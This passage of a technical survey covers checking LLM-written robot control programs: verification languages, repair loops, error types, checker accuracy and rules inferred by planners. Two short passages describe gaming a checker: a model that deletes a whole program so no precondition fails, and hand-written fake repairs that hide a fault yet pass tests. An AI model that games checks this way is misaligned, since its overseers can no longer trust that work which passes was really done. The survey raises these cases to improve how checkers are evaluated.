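A restricted language can keep branches and still be easy to check. *MobileCopilot* (Watanabe, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents MobileDSL, a language that describes a robot, its surroundings and its behaviour in one program. The compiler rejects programs that tell the robot to turn on the spot when its wheels don't allow it, or to go to a place the program hasn't defined. It also calculates the minimum time a task could take by adding the times of consecutive steps, taking the longest of overlapping steps and the shortest of alternatives. If this minimum exceeds the task's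 time limit, the compiler rejects the program. The calculation covers every branch in one pass over the program, but it is a weak test because it counts driving to a goal as zero seconds.

Coding agents that used MobileDSL produced far more working systems than agents that wrote the usual robot files directly. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 74% of 50 simulated designs completed their programmed behaviour when agents used MobileDSL, compared with 24% when they didn't. MobileDSL's restricted language for behaviour doesn't explain this gain, because the rate stayed at 74% when Watanabe and colleagues replaced only that part with ordinary files. The rate fell to 36% when they replaced the part that assembles the robot and sets up its controller.

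### VeBot: checking a program one segment at a time

Several researchers behind the twelve-command language later built VeBot, which allows branches and loops and also checks the robot's surroundings. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues) presented it at DATE 2026, a conference on electronic design. The language model writes programs in the Robot Control Language, or RCL. Its commands include `forward 3;`, `goto 1,4,90;` for a position and heading, and `grasp "bottle";`. Other commands return the objects in view or a spoken answer from the user. Conditions and loops are written as in Python.

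VeBot first checks the text of the program at three levels:

| Level | What it tests | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | whether the characters form valid words and numbers | `x = 123.23.45;` |
| Syntactic | whether the words form valid commands | `forward 10, 5;` has one argument too many |
| Semantic | whether variables exist, arguments have the right type and range, and required earlier commands are present | `goto` without an earlier `slam` |

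The `slam` command starts the software that builds a map and locates the robot on it. The only rule about command order that Nie and colleagues give as an example is that `slam` must come before `goto`, which is a precondition in the sense used here. The semantic check goes through the syntax tree from left to right, so it checks the order of commands in the text. This is a weaker guarantee than checking the order in which they run, because a `slam` inside a branch may never run.

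A program that passes becomes a control-flow graph, and a second verifier goes through it together with the robot. The verifier tracks the robot's position, the gripper's state, the objects detected so far and the part of the map the sensors have covered. For each command, it checks whether a movement would cause a collision and whether an object to be grasped is within the arm's reach. If the command passes, the verifier updates this data as if the robot had carried out the command, then moves on to the next one.

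It stops in three situations:

- The next step depends on a reading that the robot hasn't taken yet, as in `if "bottle" in list`. The robot carries out the commands verified so far, and the verifier continues with the new reading.
- A command leads into an unmapped area. The robot drives to the nearest reachable point on the known map, looks around and lets the verifier try again.
- A command would fail. The verifier sends an error message to the language model, which rewrites the rest of the program.

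VeBot avoids path explosion because it checks only the path the robot actually takes, but it may not find an error until the robot is halfway through the task. In Nie and colleagues' example, the robot has already picked up a television remote control when the verifier finds that its next destination is unreachable. In the mug program, a segment-by-segment check would pass `grasp`, wait at the `if`, and detect the closed drawer only after the robot had picked up the mug. The repair would then have to start by putting the mug down.

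Nie and colleagues tested VeBot with five models on 35 simulated household tasks, from picking up a cube to responding to "I am thirsty". They compared it with ProgPrompt, Code as Policies, and a version of Code as Policies that returns Python's error messages to the model. VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of the tasks with every model, including one small enough to run on the robot's own computer. The best result among the alternatives was 57%, for ProgPrompt with GPT-4o.

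They also ran 15 tasks on a real wheeled robot with an arm, in a single room. The table shows how many tasks succeeded, with the average number of repairs in brackets:

| Model | Code as Policies | Code as Policies with error messages | ProgPrompt | VeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 3 | 5 (4.00) | 5 (3.40) | 12 (1.87) |
| Qwen-14B | 4 | 7 (2.87) | 7 (2.93) | 13 (1.60) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 6 (3.20) | 7 (3.00) | 13 (1.40) |
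| Qwen-32B | 5 | 6 (3.20) | 8 (2.67) | 13 (1.33) |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 7 (2.87) | 8 (2.73) | 14 (1.20) |

The comparison has two limitations. A task counted as a success if the code ran without program errors or failures such as collisions, so a robot that fetched the wrong bottle without such a failure would count as successful. Also, plain Code as Policies had one attempt, while VeBot and the other two methods could make up to five repairs. Those two are the fairer comparison, and VeBot still leads them by a wide margin, with 14 successful tasks against 7 and 8 using GPT-4o.

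The repair counts also need care, because a failed task counted as five repairs in the simulated tests. The averages for the real robot fit the same rule. If the real-robot tests used it too, successful tasks with GPT-4o took about 0.9 repairs each with VeBot and 0.4 with plain Python error messages. So VeBot's averages are low mostly because it failed less often. It probably also completed harder tasks that the other methods never finished.

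The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the simpler language, the map checks and the error messages, since VeBot has all three and the alternatives have none of them in the same form.

### The repair loop and the wording of errors

VeBot's messages are part of a repair loop. The model writes a program and the checker tests it. If the checker finds an error, the model receives the program and the error messages and writes a new version. This repeats until a version passes or the system reaches a limit. Skreta and colleagues used a simple repair prompt. It repeats the language rules and the instruction, then gives the faulty program, a note that it was not correct, and the errors, one per line. It ends with "Please fix the errors". With at most ten rounds, their system produced valid procedures for 105 of 108 chemistry experiments, compared with 92 for an earlier rule-based program.

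*SkillComposer* allows five rounds and then reports an error to the user instead of running an invalid program, which could be unsafe.

A loop can also work without sending the model error messages. The system by Hu and colleagues discards a failed program and requests a new one. Raising the limit from 2 to 100 attempts helped all five of their models, but on some tasks three of them never wrote a program that ran, so retrying does not replace error feedback for small models.

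How much should the message contain? For the mug program, it could be any of these:

- The program is wrong.
- Line 3: `open("drawer")` cannot run.
- Line 3: `open("drawer")` needs an empty hand, but the robot has held the mug since line 1. This happens if the drawer starts closed.

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) compared three similar levels of detail in error messages for household plans, which were lists of actions rather than code. When told only that an action had failed, the model needed 1.08 corrections per plan. Naming the action and object reduced this to 0.93, and giving the cause reduced it to 0.72. Trying other actions without any message took 7.67. Human judges rated 41.1%, 42.2% and 42.6% of the plans correct at the three levels, so more detailed messages led to a workable plan with fewer corrections but hardly changed how often the plan was correct.

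Rewording the feedback also had only a small effect in tests on program code. Chen and colleagues replaced the raw messages of a standard parsing tool with plain sentences such as "Keywords should be lowercase." A very small model then passed the compiler on 23 of 25 tasks instead of 22, a difference that could easily be chance, and needed 1.4 rounds on average instead of 1.56. Giving a model any feedback at all made a much bigger difference. Without sample programs in the prompt, GPT-4o passed on 12 tasks at the first attempt and on 23 with feedback.

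*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) found much the same for Java programs with planted compiler errors. Models repaired 94% of the errors with the compiler's messages and 92% with simple feedback. Most were syntax errors, which a model can find by rereading the code. It is harder to spot that a robot's hand is already full, because that depends on an earlier line, so precise messages may help more with procedural errors. The drop in CAPE's number of corrections fits this, but nobody seems to have run the same comparison on robot code with current models.

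Repairing a model's own faulty code is harder than repairing a planted error, because the rest of the program may be wrong too. According to *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), feedback on six of ten types of compilation error led to a program that passed all its tests in only 12% to 15% of cases, and for undeclared variables the figure was 5%. An undeclared variable can't be fixed by changing one line in isolation, because the right value depends on how the rest of the code uses it. Procedural errors often can't be fixed in isolation either. In the mug program, the error message points to `open`, but the repair is to move `grasp` below the `if`.

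A model can also satisfy a checker with a program that doesn't do the task. If it deletes every line of the mug program, no call violates a precondition, so a checker that tests only preconditions will accept the result. The goal test from the previous section rejects the empty program unless the goal is already true at the start. Neither VeBot nor the twelve-command language has such a test.

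## Which errors do the checks catch, and how common are they?

Most errors that a symbolic check can find fall into nine kinds. In the examples below, the robot has one arm and starts with an empty hand. The drawer is closed, and a mug and a spoon are on the table. The robot's goal is to put the mug in the drawer and close the drawer.

| Error | Faulty program | Rule that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
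| Missing step | `grasp("mug"); place_in("mug", "drawer")` | `place_in` needs `Open(drawer)`, and nothing has opened it |
| Wrong order | `open("drawer"); close("drawer"); grasp("mug"); place_in("mug", "drawer")` | `place_in` needs `Open(drawer)`, which `close` made false too early |
| Redundant step | `open("drawer"); open("drawer")` | `open` needs `Closed(drawer)` |
| Non-existent object | `grasp("mgu")` | every argument must be on the list of objects |
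| Skill the object does not allow | `open("mug")` | `open(x)` needs `Openable(x)` |
| Busy gripper | `grasp("mug"); grasp("spoon")` | `grasp` needs `HandEmpty` |
| Call the robot's body does not support | `grasp("mug", arm="left")` | the robot's description lists only a right arm |
| Missing start-up call | `goto(1, 4, 90)` | `goto` needs a running map, which `slam` starts |
| Unmet goal | `open("drawer"); grasp("mug"); place_in("mug", "drawer")` | the goal includes `Closed(drawer)` |

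The kinds of error overlap. A busy gripper can also count as a wrong-order error, as in the first mug program. A robot with two arms may be able to grasp the mug and then the spoon without a problem.

The checks catch a misspelt object name more easily than the name of an object that exists but is the wrong one. If the program puts the spoon in the drawer when it should have put the mug there, every precondition holds, and only the goal test finds the mistake. The checks can also miss redundant steps. A program that needlessly opens and closes a second drawer violates no precondition and still reaches the goal.

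### What older models got wrong

*Embodied Agent Interface* has one of the most detailed breakdowns by kind of error. In 2024, its models wrote plans for household tasks as lists of actions, and a simulator sorted the failures. These are the percentages for 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, a collection of household activities, with an average of 14.6 steps:

| Model | Ran without error | Missing step | Wrong order | Action the object does not allow | Non-existent object or action | Extra step |
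|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42 | 38 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 36 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-preview | 91 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The columns without extra steps already add up to about 100, so an extra step apparently didn't stop a plan from counting as executable.

Missing steps were the most common error for all four models. Typically, a plan had the robot take something out of a container without opening it first. The model o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, made far fewer of these errors. But only 81% of its plans completed the task, and ten plans ran without an error but did not achieve the goal.

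On VirtualHome, a second simulator with shorter tasks, 72.5% of o1-preview's plans ran, compared with 81.3% of GPT-4o's. Another 11.5% of o1-preview's plans failed because they named something that didn't exist.

The best early source on errors in program code is RoboEval, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues. They gave five models 16 tasks in five wordings each and generated 50 programs per wording. Among the errors in which a program tried something the robot could not do, invented places and objects made up 34% for GPT-3.5, 68% for PaLM 2, 73% for CodeLlama and 81% for StarCoder. Other programs tried to pick up an object when the robot's hand was full, put down an object it wasn't holding, or ask a question where nobody was present. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how many programs were faulty.

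Many of the programs that ran but failed the task had trouble with a single phrase, "Come back and tell me". To come back, a program has to save the robot's location at the start:

```python
start = get_current_location()
```

Many programs left this line out. Some then guessed a destination, such as a kitchen the instruction never mentioned. Checking the call against the list of rooms catches this error if the building has no kitchen. Otherwise the call is allowed, and only a specification of where the robot must finish can catch the mistake. Tasks with an explicit destination, such as "return to the mail room", didn't have this problem.

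Very small models still leave out many necessary actions. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans that five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters wrote for 71 instructions. On average, each plan lacked 10 to 11 necessary actions, including preparatory steps and safety checks.

### "Plan Right, Then Plan Tight": reaching the goal with and without errors

Shi and colleagues tested models from 2026 on similar household tasks. Each task has a specification in BDDL, a format that lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The actions come from a separate library. The smaller benchmark, B-100, needed fourteen actions, and B-1000 needed another twenty, such as `fold` and `attach`. The model reads a request in ordinary language and a description of the scene, which includes irrelevant objects. It then writes the action calls, and the engine replays them.

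The table shows the percentage of plans that earned an Engine Pass (reached the goal) and a Strict Pass (reached the goal without an error). The B-1000 figures come from 97 tasks that Shi and colleagues kept out of training, each with both a one-armed and a two-armed robot.

| Model | B-100, Engine Pass | B-100, Strict Pass | B-1000, Engine Pass | B-1000, Strict Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
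| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.5 | 97.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.5 | 86.5 | 94.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 82.5 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 72.0 | 83.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 95.2 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

The gap between the two scores is the share of plans that reached the goal despite at least one impossible call. For Qwen3-8B on B-100, it is 15 percentage points. A check of only the final state would count all of those plans as successes. The choice of score can also change the ranking. On B-1000, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the goal slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 reached it without errors more often.

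A failed call has no effect in this engine, so a plan that tries to put a candle into a closed basket can't reach a goal that requires the candle there unless it tries again later. The plans in the gap therefore contain failed calls that the goal didn't depend on, such as opening an open basket, or calls that the plan later repeated successfully. Faults that keep a plan from its goal, such as a missing step that matters, lower both scores, so the gap mostly measures untidy planning. An untidy plan can still do harm on a real robot, for example by making it pull on a lid that is already open.

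The gap almost disappears for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and nearly all their failures are unmet goals. Gemini's overall completion rate implies that its failed plans on B-1000 achieved only about 14% of their goals on average. Some of those answers may not have contained a usable plan.

Shi and colleagues also used the engine to train Qwen3-8B. A larger model wrote several plans for each training task, and they kept the shortest one with a Strict Pass. Fine-tuning on these plans raised the Strict Pass rate on B-1000 from 77.3% to 92.3%. Reinforcement learning with the engine's reward raised it to 96.2%. They then also rewarded short answers, but only for plans with a Strict Pass. They allowed longer answers on tasks where fewer than half of the eight attempts passed. The average answer shrank from 999 to 207 tokens, and the Strict Pass rate rose to 97.3%. The highest rate for any model without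 this training was 93.8%.

The same engine graded both the training and the test, so some of this gain may come from learning the engine's particular rules. Those rules are also very abstract. For example, the `repair` action makes an object no longer broken.

Many of the remaining errors were on tasks the model could solve on another attempt. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model earned a Strict Pass on B-100 in 85.4% of single attempts, but with ten attempts per task, at least one passed on 97% of the tasks. Using a checker to reject bad attempts and trigger new ones could close most of that gap.

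### Which errors have become rarer

Violated preconditions have become much rarer in the best models. In 2024, 47% of GPT-4o's plans for the BEHAVIOR tasks failed to run. In 2026, the engine's error rate for GPT-5.4 on B-100 was 1%. The two tests used different prompts and action libraries, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the set-up alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Small models have improved less unless they are trained for the task. In the Robo-Instruct experiments, Hu and colleagues found that 38% of programs written by CodeLlama 7B without such training stopped with an execution error.

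As the planned steps improve, more of the failures come from incorrect information about the scene. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) analysed 400 failed attempts by GPT-5.4-mini on tasks that depend on earlier events. Few failures came from a faulty sequence of actions, such as placing an object in a closed container. More often, the model relied on an outdated location or failed to apply a correction it had seen. The benchmark tests memory, so many errors of this kind are to be expected. A checker can catch an outdated location if its own state is up to date, but it will repeat the mistake if it takes that state from the model's memory.

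There doesn't seem to be a published count of each kind of error in skill-calling programs written by the newest models. The nearest evidence is about a different kind of robot code. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) collected 33 real defects in Nav2, an open-source navigation system written in C++. Three Claude models each had one attempt to fix each defect. They received the relevant source files and a description of the failure, but couldn't run their patches. A physics simulation then tested each patched robot.

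| Outcome | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Ran, but the robot still failed | 23 | 22 | 21 |
| Still failed and broke something else | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Did not build | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the 99 patches failed to build, so errors that a compiler can catch were rare. The models succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts when a repair only had to keep the software from crashing, but in only 18 of 81 when the test depended on how the robot behaved.

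Newer models with better tools do far better on planted faults. Dan (2026), in *RoboDx*, let Claude Opus 5.5 edit simulated navigation software, run tests and drive the robot in a simulator. Its repairs passed the hidden driving tests on 98 of 100 tasks. But on the two-fault tasks that Dan analysed, only 17 of its 49 passing repairs removed both faults. In one example from an earlier set, the robot steered too weakly and lacked a rule to slow down in turns. After Opus fixed the steering, the missing rule no longer caused any test to fail. Of the 32 faults Opus left behind on the main tasks, 18 were settings whose correct value the documentation didn't give.

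### How to measure a checker's accuracy

A checker can be wrong in two ways. In a false acceptance, it passes a faulty program, and in a false rejection, it blocks a sound one. Suppose a model writes 200 programs, of which 160 are sound:

| | Checker passes | Checker blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound programs | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Faulty programs | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The checker accepts 6 of the 40 faulty programs, a false acceptance rate of 15%, and rejects 8 of the 160 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 5%. It classifies 186 of the 200 programs correctly, or 93%, but a checker that accepted every program would classify 80% correctly.

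If the checker's two error rates stay the same, a larger share of its rejections will be wrong as models improve. In the table, 8 of the 42 blocked programs (19%) are sound. If a better model wrote only 20 faulty programs in 200, the checker would block 17 of them and 9 sound programs, so 35% of its rejections would be wrong.

Some checkers can also return "unknown". *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), which compares a checker's verdicts on plans with the correct answers, notes that counting unknowns as valid can inflate the checker's accuracy. Counting them as invalid penalises the checker for every case it leaves undecided, so reporting them separately is clearer.

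Measuring the two error rates requires knowing which programs are faulty without relying on the checker, so Dan planted the faults. The driving tests accepted the correct repair in all 592 checks and rejected all 1,480 deliberately wrong repairs. In a harder trial, Dan added wrong edits to correct repairs, and the driving tests accepted 132 of these edits. Almost all of the 132 were harmless, and only two broke a stated requirement.

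The same method would work for a symbolic checker. One could take correct programs, delete or swap lines, and count how many of the altered versions pass. Each one that passes needs review, because some changes do no harm. For example, deleting the last line of the mug program is a fault only if the goal requires a closed drawer.

Tuzikov also measured both error rates, on much smaller samples. The simulation tests accepted 2 of 8 bad patches and rejected 1 of 6 good ones. Tuzikov then wrote 11 fake repairs that hid the symptom but left the defect in place, and the tests accepted all of them. For example, one defect causes a division by zero when a parameter is set to zero. The fake repair accepts the zero and reports success, but stores the value where no other code reads it. A stricter statistical comparison of the same runs rejected 4 of the 11 fakes and none of 5 correct repairs. An even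 stricter setting rejected 7 fakes but also 1 correct repair.

Physics simulation adds another source of false rejections, because its results vary between runs. Tuzikov's tests require three successful runs in a row, so a correct repair that succeeds 90% of the time passes only about 73% of the time (0.9³). A symbolic check of one path always gives the same answer for the same program, rules and starting state.

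A false rejection can also come from a wrong goal. Li and colleagues' survey reports that in about a quarter of the OpenRUA system's failed attempts, the success test contradicted the instruction or required something it hadn't mentioned. Shi and colleagues found a similar conflict in a BEHAVIOR task. The instruction asks the robot to put three Easter eggs next to a single tree, but the official goal puts one next to a shrub, so a program that follows the instruction exactly would fail.

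*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checkers that models write for software agents, found that some reject every test case for their task, so a few useless checkers can produce much of the overall false rejection rate. *SafePlan* (2025) measures detection on robot code by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of tasks that its verifier flags. A checker that flags 60% of tasks with a 10% false positive rate therefore scores the same as one that flags 50% with no false positives, though only the first blocks sound programs.

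Most of the robot systems described so far mainly report how often tasks succeed. Suppose the robot runs the 158 programs that passed in the example above. The 6 faulty programs fail, and 19 of the correct ones fail because of a slipping grasp or a similar fault. The robot completes 133 of 200 tasks, a success rate of 66.5%. That rate doesn't separate the other 67 tasks into 34 correct rejections, 8 false rejections, 6 false acceptances and 19 failed movements, and each group needs a different remedy.

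In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) read the code that models wrote for robot arms and sorted the unreliable behaviour into four kinds, which they call Nonsense, Disorder, Infeasible and Badpose. A symbolic check can catch steps in the wrong order, but not a bad pose, which its vocabulary cannot express. Success also depended on how the request was worded. GPT-4o put rubbish in a bin in 64% of attempts when the instruction named only the object and the action, and in 82% when it also gave the purpose. A success rate of 64% would therefore be a poor measure of how many errors a checker could have prevented.

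## Who writes the action rules, and what if the rules are wrong?

Engineers can write the action rules by hand, a model can infer them from demonstrations or documentation, or the agent that writes the program can write them too. The checker applies the rules exactly as written, so one wrong rule can produce wrong verdicts on many programs.

### Two wrong rules for the mug robot

In the action model for the mug program, `open(d)` requires `HandEmpty` and `Closed(d)`. If whoever wrote the rules forgot `HandEmpty`, the faulty program, which grasps the mug before it opens the drawer, passes. The drawer is still closed after `grasp("mug")`, and the weakened rule for `open` requires nothing else. The preconditions of the last two calls also hold, and the final state satisfies the goal. But on the real robot, the gripper is still holding the mug when it reaches for the drawer handle.

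Now suppose the rule for `open` is complete, but an engineer who worries about the arm hitting an open drawer has added `Closed(drawer)` to the preconditions of `grasp`. If the arm can reach the mug without touching the drawer, this condition is unnecessary. It blocks the correct program at its second call, because the drawer is open by then.

| Wrong rule | Program | Verdict | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
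| `open` lacks `HandEmpty` | `grasp`, `open`, `place_in`, `close` | passes (false acceptance) | fails at `open` |
| `grasp` also needs `Closed(drawer)` | `open`, `grasp`, `place_in`, `close` | blocked at `grasp` (false rejection) | would work |

The extra condition makes the task impossible under the written rules. The robot may grasp the mug only while the drawer is closed, and may open the drawer only while its hand is empty, so it can never hold the mug while the drawer is open. No program can pass the check, so a repair loop would run until it reached its limit.

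A quick way to test an action model is therefore to give its rules to a planner, along with a task that the robot can certainly do. If no plan exists, something in the rules or the starting facts is wrong. But the test can't reveal a missing precondition, because removing a precondition never invalidates a plan. The planner still finds one, and it may well be the faulty mug program. Several of the systems below use this test, so they are better at detecting unnecessary preconditions than missing ones.

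### Rules written by engineers

Writing rules by hand takes time and expertise, as Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*. The ten action models in their experiments, all from planning competitions, each contain 14 to 109 preconditions and effects. Household robots need rule sets of a similar size. The SCOPE system of Zhan and colleagues uses a hand-written file of 22 actions for the VirtualHome simulator.

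That file shows how easily an engineer can miss a rule. Its `grab` action requires a free hand and a portable object within reach, but it doesn't require the object's container to be open, so a plan that takes milk out of a closed fridge would pass. Forgetting to open a container was a typical mistake of the language models tested in 2024. The rules also don't delete the fact that the robot is next to the fridge when it walks to another room, so a plan could open the fridge from the bedroom. The rules that Zhan and colleagues wrote for a second simulator, ALFRED, handle both cases correctly. SCOPE also runs its plans in the simulator, which may expose such gaps, but a checker working alone would accept the plans.

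Sometimes the rules lack a whole action. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a robot whose rules had no action for starting a microwave, so the planner reported the task as unsolvable. A language model then proposed a `start-microwave` action based on the rules, the task and the error. The system starts such a repair only when planning fails, so a missing precondition wouldn't trigger one.

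Language models can also look for faults in existing rules. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested this on twelve action models with preconditions and effects added or removed at random. One version of their prompt contained only the damaged rules, so the language model had to infer what each action should do from names such as `open`. The other also included test plans, some that had to work and some that had to fail at a particular step. For the mug robot, the correct program would have to work, and `grasp("mug")` followed by `open("drawer")` would have to fail at the second call. These two tests would expose both wrong rules in the table.

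The comparison was a symbolic algorithm that searches for the smallest set of changes that satisfies every test. It ignores the names, so it can't distinguish a sensible change from an odd one. It undid 41% of the planted faults, and 69% of its changes were right. The best language model, GLM 5.2, undid 83%, and 93% of its changes were right, even without seeing the tests. But its repaired rules satisfied only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one of the twelve action models. The highest average for any language model was 92%. So language models are better at guessing what the author meant, but only the algorithm guarantees that the tests pass. It would make sense for a language model to propose changes and for a program to run the tests on them before anyone adopts the changes.

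### Rules inferred from demonstrations and text

In *Code Models are Zero-Shot Precondition Reasoners* (2023), Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues made an early attempt to extract rules from demonstrations. They rewrote each demonstration as a program, with one function call per action or observation. To find an action's preconditions, they gave a code model a demonstration and the start of the action's function, ending in `assert`, which the model completed with a condition. They collected many conditions and tested each one by running all the demonstrations with it in place. The expert's actions were all legal, so any condition that made a demonstration fail had to be wrong. They kept the strictest of the remaining conditions.

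They tested this on booking dialogues and on ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks. With StarCoder, a model with 16 billion parameters, the inferred rules allowed 78% of the legal uses of an action in the dialogues and 81% in the household tasks, and would have wrongly blocked the rest. The rules still helped an agent that reasoned in writing before each ALFWorld action. Its share of legal actions rose from 81% to 96%, and its success rate rose from 44% to 48%.

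Keeping the strictest conditions tends to produce rules with unnecessary requirements. In the restaurant dialogues, the assistant may give a detail whenever the user has asked for it. But in every demonstration where it did so, a database search had already succeeded, so the inferred rule also required a successful search and blocked 43% of the legal uses. In ALFWorld, the inferred rule for switching something on required the agent to be holding an object, probably because the demonstrations used lamps only to examine things.

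Other rules were too weak. The inferred rule for heating food didn't require a microwave. Expert demonstrations contain no failed attempts to heat food in a fridge, so they didn't reveal the missing condition. Similarly, an expert who always opens the drawer before picking up the mug never shows whether the robot could open it with its hand full.

Newer models recover most rules from written descriptions. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5-mini the name of each action, the types of its arguments and a short description of what it changes. A program checked the form of each rule, and a language model checked whether the rules fit together. Two planners then tried one sample task. If at least one found a plan, the rules were final. Otherwise the language model revised them, for up to three rounds.

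The finished rules contained 98% to 99% of the correct preconditions and 97% of the correct effects. A planner could solve 93% to 95% of new tasks with them, compared with 53% and 71% when the same two language models wrote the rules in one go. The hardest action model, for a bartending robot, had 109 preconditions and effects, and only 33% to 47% of its tasks were solved.

These scores don't show whether the rules are accurate enough for a checker. The 98% is the share of correct preconditions that are present, so superfluous ones don't lower it. Superfluous preconditions can lower the share of solved tasks, but missing ones can't, because a task counts as solved if the planner finds a plan under the generated rules. Even a few missing preconditions matter if a common skill depends on them. The test with planted faults from the previous section would count both the faulty programs that the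 checker accepts and the correct ones that it rejects.

### Correcting the rules after a failure

*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) adds evidence from running the plan. Its system receives one recorded demonstration, a task description, the names of the robot's actions and a list of objects. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, writes the predicates, the action rules, the starting facts and the goal. The system then corrects them in two stages.

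In the first stage, a parser checks the form of the rules and a planner looks for a plan. An empty plan also counts as an error, because it means the goal is already true at the start. This could happen in one of the tasks, an oil change, which begins and ends with the cap screwed onto the engine. The model has to create a predicate such as "the cap has been opened once" to distinguish the start from the goal. The model also compares the starting facts with the first image and the plan with the task description.

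In the second stage, a simulated robot runs the plan. If it fails, for example because it tries to pick up an apple with a full gripper, the system reports the failed action to the model, which corrects the rules. Such a failure would reveal a missing `HandEmpty`. If the plan runs, the system finds the matching part of the demonstration for each action and checks whether the action's preconditions and effects hold in both recordings. The model can call one tool that measures distances between objects and another that looks up earlier facts.

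The table shows results for GPT-5.5 on six engine and kitchen tasks, with ten trials each:

| Method | Found a workable plan (%) | Plan matched the demonstrated task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as first written | 82 | 55 |
| After the first stage | 97 | 77 |
| After both stages | 95 | 93 |
| No rules, model writes the plan directly | 92 | 78 |

After the first stage, a planner almost always found a plan, but about a fifth of the plans were for something other than the demonstrated task. At that point, the rules gave no advantage over letting the model write the plan itself. The advantage came from running the plan and comparing it with the demonstration. Corrections can also make the rules worse. On the longest kitchen task, the planner found a plan in all ten trials after the first stage but in only nine after the second, and Kamale and Berenson warn that a misread image can lead the model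 to make a valid rule wrong. The rules also cover only the demonstrated task, so a checker for a general-purpose robot would need many demonstrations.

SCOPE also learns from both a validator and a simulated run, but it mainly corrects the list of facts and leaves the hand-written action rules as they are. If the robot fails to pick up an object, SCOPE can record that the object isn't graspable. It also keeps track of which facts were often missing or wrong. Zhan and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on a series of tasks that kept introducing actions the system hadn't needed before. In the larger VirtualHome scenes, it completed 79.4% of these tasks, compared with 54.5% for the next best system, which used only the validator's messages. In small scenes that didn't change, a system built around a classical planner did slightly better, with 90.1% against SCOPE's 88.2%.

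Zhan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of feedback. The facts were complete enough for a planner in 80.2% of tasks with messages from the simulated run alone, 86.5% with the validator alone, and 92.6% with both. The share of goal conditions that SCOPE achieved hardly differed, at 81.6%, 80.3% and 82.1%. They warn that corrections based only on the validator can move the facts further from reality. In the mug example, a model could clear the message "`HandEmpty` is missing" by adding `HandEmpty` to the list while the robot is still holding the mug.

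### Predictive Code World: an agent that writes its own rules

The system of Wang and colleagues, Predictive Code World, has the same agent write both the rules and the program. This saves the engineer's work, and the agent can record exactly the facts that one task needs. Cameras and perception software supply outlines, distances and boxes around objects, but a program needs to know how far the drawer is open. Before writing the program, the agent therefore writes a "code world" with three functions:

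| Function | What it computes | Example: putting a bowl into a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| State map | named facts from the robot's observations, with units and evidence | the handle is 0.159 m from its closed position |
| Effect model | the facts to expect after a movement | a handle held by the gripper moves with the pull |
| Goal map | whether the goal holds, and how far away it is | the drawer is open by more than 0.10 m and the bowl is inside |

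The state map computes the facts s = σ(o) from an observation o. The effect model predicts the next facts ŝ′ = f(s, u) after a movement u, and the goal map g evaluates the result. The main difference from the action models described so far is that facts can be measurements, such as 0.159 m, as well as true or false. The effect model also includes the preconditions, which are not listed separately. For example, it predicts that the handle will move only if the gripper is holding it.

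The agent then rehearses each version of its program offline, which is a form of forward simulation. The program runs as usual, but the effect model handles every call to the robot's functions, as the stand-in skills did in the mug example. If earlier trials exist, the agent also replays the program against their records. It discards versions that raise an error or don't reach the goal in the code world, and the rest go on to trials in a physics simulator.

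During the trials, the program also reads facts from the code world instead of raw perception data, and measures again if a movement doesn't have the expected effect. After a failed trial, the agent receives a record of which fact went wrong. In one trial, a moka pot ended up 0.34 m from the burner, and the record showed that the program had lost track of the pot while carrying it. The agent's next version of the program succeeded in 7 of 15 development trials, up from 3.

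Wang and colleagues tested the system on 80 tasks from LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark that changes the positions of objects or the tasks themselves. Each task had 50 starting situations that the agent hadn't seen. The comparison system, ASPIRE, also writes and repairs robot programs, but without a code world. Both systems can improve themselves by developing the programs again over several rounds with notes from earlier ones. The table shows success rates in per cent:

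| System | Language model | Without self-improvement | With self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE | Qwen3.8-Flash | 49.4 | 63.8 |
| Code world only | Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.2 | |
| Full Predictive Code World | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83.4 | 89.4 |
| ASPIRE | Claude Opus 5.5 | | 98.8 |
| ASPIRE | Claude Opus 5 | | 94.5 |
| ASPIRE | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 65.7 |

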